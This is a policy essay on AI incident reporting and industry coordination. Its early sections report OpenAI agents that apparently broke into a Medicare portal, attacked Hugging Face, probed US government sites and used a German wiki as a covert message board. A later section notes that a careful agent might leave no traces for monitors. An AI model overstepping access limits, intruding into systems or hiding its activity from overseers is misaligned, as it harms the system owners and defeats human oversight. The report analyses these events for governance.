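On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents had accessed public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials, seen non-public information or changed anything. The access took place over the summer, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026).

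Transluce, which later joined OpenAI's pilot for embedded evaluators, published its own findings the same day. Agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at websites of five states, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

It is unclear who noticed the intrusions first. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, writes that OpenAI missed them and Transluce found them. Huamani and Burke credit OpenAI's own review and report that Transluce gave the company new details about activity already known. They do not say when OpenAI noticed the access or when it told each agency, so the length of the delay is also unclear.

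The dates are much clearer for a more serious incident in Australia. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The timeline below also includes a German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

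| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
| 21 June | OpenAI apparently learns what its agents are doing on the German wiki |
| Summer | Agents access the SEC and Census Bureau data |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare incident |
| Early September | Reuters reports the wiki incident |
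| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian agency that runs Medicare |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes reports on six incidents |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses the access to American government websites |

### Where the warnings stalled

A company in a hurry is likely to miss warning signs. The New York Times described internal warnings given at OpenAI months before the Hugging Face attack about poor monitoring of new models during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to Görgen's summary. This is the most direct evidence in the case that competition interfered with early warning, though it isn't proof. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that it missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

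Outsiders sometimes noticed incidents faster. Within hours of the Reuters story about the wiki, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, was finding other sites where agents had posted. He had told his own AI agent to search for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the online group he belongs to has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. Such searches make companies more likely to be caught hiding an incident, but they work only when agents leave public traces.

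A company that notices something odd has reasons to decide it is minor. OpenAI says most of the activity it has reviewed was routine research on public websites, which may well be true. The failed attack on the Education Department's site did no known harm, but it is useful evidence of what an agent may try. The news site Common Dreams, summarising a Reuters report, wrote that some OpenAI investigators who wanted to look harder at behaviour like that on the wiki "met resistance from others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers". OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged the investigation.

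Lawyers would have had reason to worry about disclosure. On 4 August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. A legal advocacy group has also sued the company under California's anti-hacking law. Other companies could conclude that disclosing an incident could lead to prosecution. Even a monopoly would then have a reason to stay silent, and competition adds another, because rivals can use the news to win over nervous customers.

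OpenAI stayed quiet about the wiki for weeks (Nolan, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). It also left the Medicare case out of the six incidents it published on 16 September, although it had told the Australian agency about it six days earlier. Altman admitted that disclosure had "not been as fast as we would have liked" (The Irish Times, *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites*, 2026).

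Even when a company does send a warning, the right people may see it late. OpenAI sent its Medicare warning to a public mailbox for security tips, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency saw it. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The news reached his office about 92 days after the break-in. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, at least 29 more before it told Australia, and nine inside the Australian government. Competition may help explain OpenAI's part of the delay, but not the time the warning sat unread in the mailbox.

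American authorities may have had a similar problem. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI's reply to questions about the Hugging Face attack did not name any government agency the company had informed.

### Warning a rival, and acting on the warning

The details that make a warning useful may also be trade secrets. Suppose a company finds that one of its training exercises taught agents to break out of their test environment. A rival that hears about the exercise can avoid the same mistake, but it also learns something about how the company trains agents. Sharing news of an unexpectedly strong ability is riskier still, because rivals learn what is possible and might hurry to match it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence about its research. A company can reduce the problem by sharing only the signs to look for, such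 as the agents' odd names, and keeping the training method secret.

Rivals seem to respond to warnings. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, several competitors, including Anthropic, reported similar incidents within days or weeks. The disclosure may have prompted them to search their own records, or they may have felt safer admitting to incidents after OpenAI had. Either way, the warning came after the damage, and OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack quiet for long, since Hugging Face had already noticed it. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Hugging Face had alerted the FBI.

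A private channel for such warnings already exists in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members, who by then included Amazon and Meta, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company can warn its rivals there without publicity, although competition law limits what they may discuss. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the arrangement works. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI used the channel to warn the other members before July. No Chinese developer belonged to the forum when the agreement was announced.

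A company that acts on a warning can lose some of its lead. On 23 October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The company had announced new safeguards earlier, but Görgen notes that it admitted to another intrusion on 20 September. An agent that never practises on the real web may be worse at using it, so OpenAI could fall behind developers that still allow internet access during training.

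Governments need warnings specific enough to act on. *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August former officials warned that autonomous agents might intrude into government systems without anyone intending it. The prediction was good, but it was too general for the SEC to know which of its websites to check.

### Four channels compared

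| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if danger is imminent | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summaries |
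| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; in the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets |
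| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | None published | Other member companies | Private |
| US–China channel | "AI incidents", undefined | None published | The other government | No published terms |

Neither law clearly covers what happened on the American government websites. Reading public SEC data injured nobody, and the European definition also generally requires serious harm. California's clause on deception could apply only if the agents had evaded OpenAI's controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether they had. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's McCandlish said that threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The European Code fits that incident better, because it sets a five-day deadline for a first report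 on a serious cybersecurity breach.

If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the Medicare incident, OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to an office in California, which has no duty to pass it on to the Australian government. These laws were written to inform the regulator, so a foreign victim could still be the last to learn of an incident. The White House Accord would not help because, as Görgen points out, no reports under it go to any public authority.

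There is no public sign that either government had used the US–China channel by early December 2026. They could have used it secretly. The publicly known incidents hit American, German and Australian systems, so the US had no obvious reason to contact China.

The channel could be most valuable for preventing mistaken accusations. Hugging Face called the FBI without knowing that the intruder was neither a human hacker nor a foreign adversary. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect American spies. A quick message from Washington could calm them, but only if the company had noticed the break-in and told the US government. If the company took 54 days to find the break-in, Washington would have no explanation to offer in the meantime.

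Beijing might not believe the message either, because a spy agency that was caught could also blame a runaway AI agent. The company might be able to use its logs to prove that the break-in was an accident, but sharing them would show a rival power how it trains and tests its models. The two governments would do better to agree before a crisis on what evidence to exchange, and perhaps on a neutral expert to examine it.

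### The system Xi Jinping called for

In July 2026, Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". The OpenAI incidents show that all three functions are weak. Monitoring and early warning would presumably alert the people at risk, and emergency response would give them a plan. Xi had used almost the same words in April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership.

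China has given little public detail about who would run such a system, which signs would trigger a warning, or whether foreign governments would receive one. Xi's phrase could describe separate national systems or a shared international one. If each country built its own, governments would still need a way to send warnings to one another.

China's existing rules on cybersecurity incidents give some idea of what Beijing might want. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a significant incident, and most other network operators have had four. California allows 15 days, but an hour is barely enough to establish that something has happened, let alone that an AI agent did it. The reports go to Chinese authorities. The rules cover attacks on networks, so a developer that noticed an alarming ability in an unreleased model would probably have nothing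 to report.

### The nuclear precedent

States have had a working early-warning system for nuclear accidents for forty years. On 28 April 1986, workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected radioactive contamination from Chernobyl, more than a thousand kilometres away. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening, two days after the explosion. In September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

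The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material could cross a border and matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happens must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and say what happened, when and where. It may mark some information as confidential. Each state must also name a contact point, and the IAEA must keep its own available at all hours. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

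Much of the convention could be copied for AI. It doesn't limit anyone's reactors or require inspections, which is probably why Cold War rivals could agree on it within five months. It covers accidents that are likely to cause a radioactive release, so a government need not wait for harm before warning others. A list of contact points would have prevented Australia's problem with the mailbox.

The comparison with nuclear accidents fails when it comes to detection. Radiation crosses borders whether or not a government admits to a leak, and neighbours can measure it. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, although Russia denied responsibility. The traces that volunteers found on 14 websites are a weak equivalent, because a more careful agent might leave none. An AI company that finds a dangerous ability in an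 unreleased model can keep it secret far more easily than a reactor operator can hide a meltdown.

A nuclear warning also gives rivals less useful information. Telling Sweden about the fire at Chernobyl would not have helped it build better reactors, but telling a rival about an AI system's new abilities may help it build a better model. Reactors also have known owners and fixed locations. When a downloaded copy of an open-weight model causes trouble, the country where the developer works may not know about it, and the country where the copy is running may be hard to identify.

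### False alarms and unclear thresholds

AI companies also have far more events to sort through than nuclear operators do. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. Suppose a company scans one billion runs, and 1,000 of them contain an intrusion. A monitor that catches 99 percent of intrusions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless runs would raise 990 correct alarms and about a million false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. If the company forwarded every alarm, nobody would read them.

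A second check that is equally accurate and makes independent errors would leave about 980 real intrusions and 1,000 false alarms, which human investigators could handle. The added delay is worthwhile for most incidents, but not for an attack in progress on a hospital. The European Code partly allows for urgent cases by setting shorter deadlines for some graver harms and letting companies send a brief first report and update it later.

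Setting the threshold is harder, because a system that waits for serious harm can't give early warning. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) comes from a monitor that separates incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The failed attack on the Education Department's website would be closer to a hazard. A rule could require prompt reports of incidents and a monthly summary of hazards, so that officials would see patterns without responding to each failed attempt. Nuclear regulators similarly use a public scale from 0 to 7, which lets them announce a minor event without implying that it is as serious as Chernobyl.

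OpenAI has begun to set its own standard. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company said it was "past time" to define when and how it shares such incidents. The resulting document, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, sets out what the company will disclose and what each report will include. OpenAI also introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It has since stressed that a notice to an outside organisation does not necessarily mean a security incident occurred. This distinction is sensible, because a company will send more early notices if they aren't treated as admissions of fault.

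A voluntary framework still lets the company decide what to include, and the missing Medicare case shows why that is a weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also planning a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Görgen says would define how companies report incidents. These companies know more than anyone about what can go wrong, and a common definition would keep a company from looking more dangerous just because it is more candid. But they would also be deciding how much they have to admit. A public authority could take their advice on the technical details and set the reporting threshold itself.

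Legal protection could make companies more willing to report incidents. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run system, and if they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that promptly reported a failed break-in by one of its AI agents, while leaving it liable for any damage and for incidents it hid. The rule would do less to ease the fear of helping a rival. A company safe from prosecution could still not want Moonshot or Google to know what its next model can do.

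## Sharing benefits and responsibility so that restraint pays

A company that delays a model or admits to a near miss bears most of the resulting losses, while its rivals and the public get most of the benefit. Laws and contracts can shift that balance by charging companies that race or paying those that hold back. Companies can also promise to hold back if their rivals do. The game between two companies gives an idea of how large a charge or payment would have to be. Each company earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing.

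### How penalties, transfers and conditions change the game

In this game, a company always gets 1 more by racing than by holding back, so any penalty above 1 for racing makes restraint the better choice, even for a company that doesn't trust its rival. With a penalty of 1.5, a company that races alone gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. If its rival races, it loses 0.5 by racing too and gets 0 by holding back.

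A transfer from a company that races alone to the one that holds back has the same threshold. If the transfer is 1.5, the racer again keeps 2.5. The company that holds back receives 1.5, more than the 1 it would earn by racing too. Each company therefore does better by holding back whatever its rival does, and if both see this, neither has to make the transfer.

Suppose instead that each company makes a conditional commitment to hold back only as long as the other does, and that each notices at once if the other races. A company that breaks the agreement then earns 1 instead of 4, because its rival starts racing too. Joint restraint is stable, but so is joint racing, because a company that expects its rival to race gains nothing by offering to hold back.

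| Arrangement | Both restrain | One races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 3 each | Racer 4, other 0 | 1 each |
| Penalty of 1.5 for racing | 3 each | Racer 2.5, other 0 | −0.5 each |
| Transfer of 1.5 from a lone racer | 3 each | Racer 2.5, other 1.5 | 1 each |
| Conditional commitment, breach noticed at once | 3 each | 1 each | 1 each |

In practice it takes time to notice a breach. Let d be the share of the race that passes before the careful company finds out. If earnings build up evenly, the cheat earns 1 + 3d in total and the careful company 1 − d. Making the commitment is then worthwhile only if the chance that the rival will keep its side is above

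d / (2(1 − d)).

If a breach stays hidden for a tenth of the race, a 6 percent chance is enough. If it stays hidden for half the race, the chance must be above 50 percent, and if it stays hidden for more than two thirds, no amount of trust is enough. Monitoring can therefore replace much of the trust that rivals lack, but only if it detects breaches quickly.

### Penalties: liability and insurance

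Legal liability makes a company pay for harm it does to others. Suppose that racing adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that does 200 units of damage. A company that must pay in full loses 2 units on average by racing, which is enough to deter it. But a company worth only 50 units can lose at most 50, so its average loss is half a unit, which is too little to stop it from racing.

Compulsory insurance could fix this. An insurer that covered the whole 200 units would have to charge about 2 units extra for the risk of racing, and the company would pay before anything went wrong. This works only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If it can't, both pay the same premium, and a developer can't lower its premium by being careful.

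Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to carry insurance. Insurers have little past data for pricing a catastrophe, and one flaw in a popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes extra damages in smaller cases where something far worse could easily have happened. A company that could never cover the damage from a catastrophe would then have to pay for the risk while it still had the money.

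American nuclear law goes further and makes competitors share the cost of an accident. Private insurers would not cover a large reactor accident alone, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each reactor site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The owners therefore have a strong reason to monitor one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded an institute that inspects their plants, and its ratings affect what they pay for some of their insurance.

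A similar pool for AI companies could backfire if it divided the costs equally. With five members, a company that caused 200 units of damage would pay only 40, so racing would cost it 0.4 units on average and its four rivals 1.6 together. To prevent this, the company that caused the harm would have to pay a large part before the pool covered the rest, or pay higher contributions if inspectors found it careless. Membership would probably have to be compulsory, because a company outside the pool would pay nothing towards the others' accidents.

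Sacks and Amodei, who disagree about much else in AI policy, both support liability. Europe's new product liability rules compensate only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to sue under other laws. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to win damages for harm done by AI, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Transfers: profits, computing power and access

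No frontier developer is publicly known to have agreed to pay a rival that held back, though shareholdings come close to such an agreement. If each of the two companies in the game owned more than a quarter of the other, more than 1 of the 4 units earned by a company that raced alone would automatically go to its careful rival, which is enough to make both hold back. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, but Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google. Competition authorities are rightly wary of such holdings, because a company that owns part of its rival also gains less by undercutting the rival's prices.

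*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to share part of any extraordinarily large profits with everybody. In Armstrong's model, such a promise would lower enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival wins. If five teams do not know any team's capability, including their own, and enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, each raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 percent. The promise costs little while huge profits are remote, but investors have more reason to resist it as those profits come closer. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, with any excess going to its non-profit parent, and dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

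Some proposals share benefits without rewarding restraint. In June 2026 Amodei suggested wage insurance and possibly a universal basic income or universal capital accounts, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These could help people who lose their jobs to AI. But a company would pay the same taxes for them whether it had raced or held back, so they would not give it a reason to hold back.

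Most offers of help to poorer countries also come without any condition that they support limits on AI. Ding Yihao (2026), in *协同推进全球人工智能伦理治理* ("Jointly advancing the global ethical governance of AI"), calls for public computing power, data and basic models for small companies, research institutes and less developed regions. Ding, a professor at Northeastern University in Shenyang, wants this to stop a few countries and companies from monopolising the technology and the right to make its rules. That is a reasonable aim, but countries that would receive the help regardless of what they did would have no new reason to support limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology to states on the condition that they give up nuclear weapons. No comparable bargain exists for AI, and American and Chinese export controls instead restrict access to technology.

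### Conditional commitments: mutual pacing and OpenAI's charter

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company stopped. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that none had any assurance the others would stop too. The letter imposed no penalty, offered no payment and included no way to check compliance, so no company had reason to stop racing on its own.

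In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. A stated expectation is weaker than a promise, and since the offer depends on developers in more than one country, it will do little until Chinese developers join. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic also favours a treaty to slow recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the talks that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Trump's opposition to global rules is an obstacle to such a treaty.

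OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The rival must be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If OpenAI were the runner-up and kept this promise, the leader would no longer have to compromise on safety to stay ahead of it. In Armstrong's formula, the leader could choose its level of safety according to its lead over the next company still in the race.

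OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival had good enough values, and its charter gives no test for that. Felstead points out that OpenAI can hardly be accused of changing a standard it never set. The clause also assumes one clear leader. If three rivals each had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, OpenAI would have to choose which to help, and the other two would still be racing.

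### When competition law forbids a joint pause

American competition (antitrust) law makes many agreements between rivals risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", which means the companies can't defend the agreement by arguing that it did some good. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output.

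A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output, since competitors promise not to develop or release products. Felstead assesses four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In each version, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until the danger is under control.

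| Version | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to test, notify one another and pause | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each company contracts with the same auditor, and pauses if its own or another's model fails | Uncertain, but with a better case for the rule of reason |
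| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None from antitrust law |

If companies arrange a pause by themselves, a more reliable arrangement carries more legal risk. Commitments, duties to notify and penalties for cheating assure each company that the others will stop, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement. A law avoids this problem, as would a treaty that governments implement through their own laws.

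Safety may not be a good defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous construction. The court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who weren't customers, but a company would have to go through years of litigation to find out. Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages. If a court found that a six-month pause had cost ten million subscribers $5 a month each, or $300 million in total, the damages would be $900 million.

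On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those services, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow down when Amodei published a call for pacing on 12 September and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed it the same day. They accept that each company may slow down alone, and that all of the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption.

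The case seems weak on the facts reported so far. Supporting an idea in public is different from agreeing to carry it out, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by rivals does not by itself prove a conspiracy. But the case is still a problem for anyone hoping to use conditional commitments. If one company publishes an offer to pause when its rivals do, and the rivals publish matching offers, a plaintiff can describe those offers as a contract made in public.

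Much other safety work carries less antitrust risk. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and Felstead thinks that joint testing, incident reports and shared models for safety research may well be lawful. Companies would get into trouble if, for instance, they also agreed on a minimum price for their safest models or told each other their planned release dates. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the companies' request for a waiver suggests. Pauses are the main difficulty, and they are also where companies most need assurance about one another.

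### Four legal remedies

Felstead proposes two changes to legislation and two that regulators could make on their own. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already stops courts from treating joint research as automatically illegal, and companies that notify the government are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. The act would probably cover joint tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that have specific safety triggers, a time limit and a transparent process that others can review.

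Congress could also copy the antitrust exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. A draft by the Law Reform Institute would exempt companies that exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from frontier models. Regulators could still ask a court to stop conduct that harmed competition. This would help rivals warn each other early, though the draft's wording does not clearly cover a promise to stop building something.

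The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue new guidelines that include a safe harbour for AI safety without waiting for Congress. Their old guidelines, withdrawn in December 2024, generally treated joint research as safe if at least three other independent groups were doing comparable work. A pause by all the leading developers would fail that test. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over a proposed plan. Neither remedy would have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, because neither binds private plaintiffs.

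Congress has come closer to acting than the public argument suggests. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In August, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argued in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* for a bill to protect legitimate work on security risks. In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, and opposition hardened. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant the companies an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust shield (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October, the administration was calling the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin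 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidelines or prompt review letters would be useful. One argued that developers had already shown they lack the incentive to prevent large risks, so regulation in advance would be better than any private agreement. Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to start work. That is true of work on testing and evaluators, but a binding pause among competitors would still be legally dangerous.

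### A developer, a deployer and a victim in three countries

Penalties work only if someone can collect them. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model, a German company builds an agent with it, and the agent wrecks a Brazilian firm's computer systems. Ding notes that when a developer and the platform using its technology are in different jurisdictions, it is much harder to establish who is responsible and to coordinate authorities. Ding calls for shared procedures for evidence and a clear division of jurisdiction and responsibility, but does not say how to divide them.

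In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who considered developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities most responsible for dealing with AI's risks, and users and the general public most vulnerable to them. The study defines responsibility by who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. By these tests, the Chinese developer would be responsible for abilities it failed to test before publication, and the German company for removing safeguards or giving the agent passwords it did not need.

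American legislators have also leaned towards making developers responsible. A draft bill from June 2026 put most duties on those who build frontier models and left most companies that use them outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). This makes sense for dangers that only the developer can measure. It would be unfair to the developer if a user had deliberately removed the safeguards, and it would not help the Brazilian firm if the developer were in China.

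A victim may not be fully paid even when a court divides the blame fairly. If a court holds a German company wholly responsible for damage of 100 to a Brazilian firm, but the company has only 5, the Brazilian firm bears the other 95. European product law partly addresses this by letting injured people claim from an importer or representative in the EU when the manufacturer is elsewhere. It exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for harm the product causes, which would give the German company a reason to test a free model before using it.

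Other dangerous industries have treaties for these cases. Under the nuclear liability conventions, the operator of the reactor pays even if it was not careless, and the courts of the country where the accident happened generally hear the claims. The Soviet Union had joined none of these conventions before Chernobyl and paid nothing to its neighbours. For oil spills, the shipowner and its insurer pay up to a limit, and an international fund supported by companies that receive oil covers additional damage. Neither the United States nor mainland China belongs to that fund, which is a bad sign for a similar fund for AI.

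The space treaties are more encouraging because both countries have accepted them. Under the 1972 liability convention, a state that launches an object must pay for damage the object does on the ground in another country, even if a private company built it and nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. A similar rule for AI would make the developer's government liable to the victim's government. The Brazilian firm would not have to sue in Shanghai, and Beijing would have a financial reason to make Chinese developers more careful.

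A satellite has a known owner, though, and investigators can recover its debris. A model used in an attack may be harder to trace, because people might have copied, modified and renamed it several times beforehand. A government might also refuse to pay for damage that foreigners caused with a model that one of its companies gave away. The rule would work best for agents that a developer runs itself, as in the Medicare case, where OpenAI had the logs and admitted that the agent was its own.

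### The case against coordination

Slowing AI development can do harm even if every company behaves honestly. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a year's delay could mean many preventable deaths. If AI could prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, the delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. But lowering the chance of human extinction by a little more than 0.4 percentage points would save over 30 million lives on average, not counting future generations. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends largely on whether the extra year would make AI safer at all. Agreements that slow the most dangerous research but let hospitals and scientists use existing models would reduce the harm from delay.

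Companies might also use safety as an excuse for a cartel. Carmakers have done something similar. In 1969 the American government accused the largest ones of using a joint research programme as cover for a years-long conspiracy to hold back pollution controls. They settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. Members of an AI cartel could likewise agree to adopt weak safeguards and not to exceed them.

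Good design can prevent much of this. Companies could agree on minimum precautions that every member is free to exceed, with officials attending the meetings and the results published. Limits on the pace of development are harder to defend, because the delay that gives safety researchers time also spares companies the expense of keeping up with one another. No rule can separate these two effects. A government could at least ask the companies to spend the savings on safety, which would be a useful test of their motives.

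Coordination could also protect the companies already in the lead. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, predicts that regulation will do this. An agreement that let every company improve by the same amount each year would keep the leaders ahead, because no one behind them could catch up. An agreement that made all companies stop at the same level of capability would let smaller rivals reach that level. But the leader has little reason to sign the second kind, and the models of races suggest that evenly matched competitors are the most tempted to cut corners once the pause ends. Fairness to the companies that are behind therefore conflicts with safety after the pause, and no proposal discussed here resolves that conflict.

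Outsiders to an agreement can free-ride by racing while its members wait. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used three measures against a similar problem. It took effect only once countries responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had joined. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer members' extra costs. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

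An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol by taking effect only when both the United States and China had ratified it, denying advanced chips to non-members and offering members access to useful models. It would be harder to sustain than the ozone treaty, though. Manufacturers had substitutes for most of the ozone-damaging chemicals, but a government that wants superintelligence for military reasons may accept no substitute. Customs officers also can't stop people from downloading a model, and the threat to withhold chips weakens as China learns to make its own.

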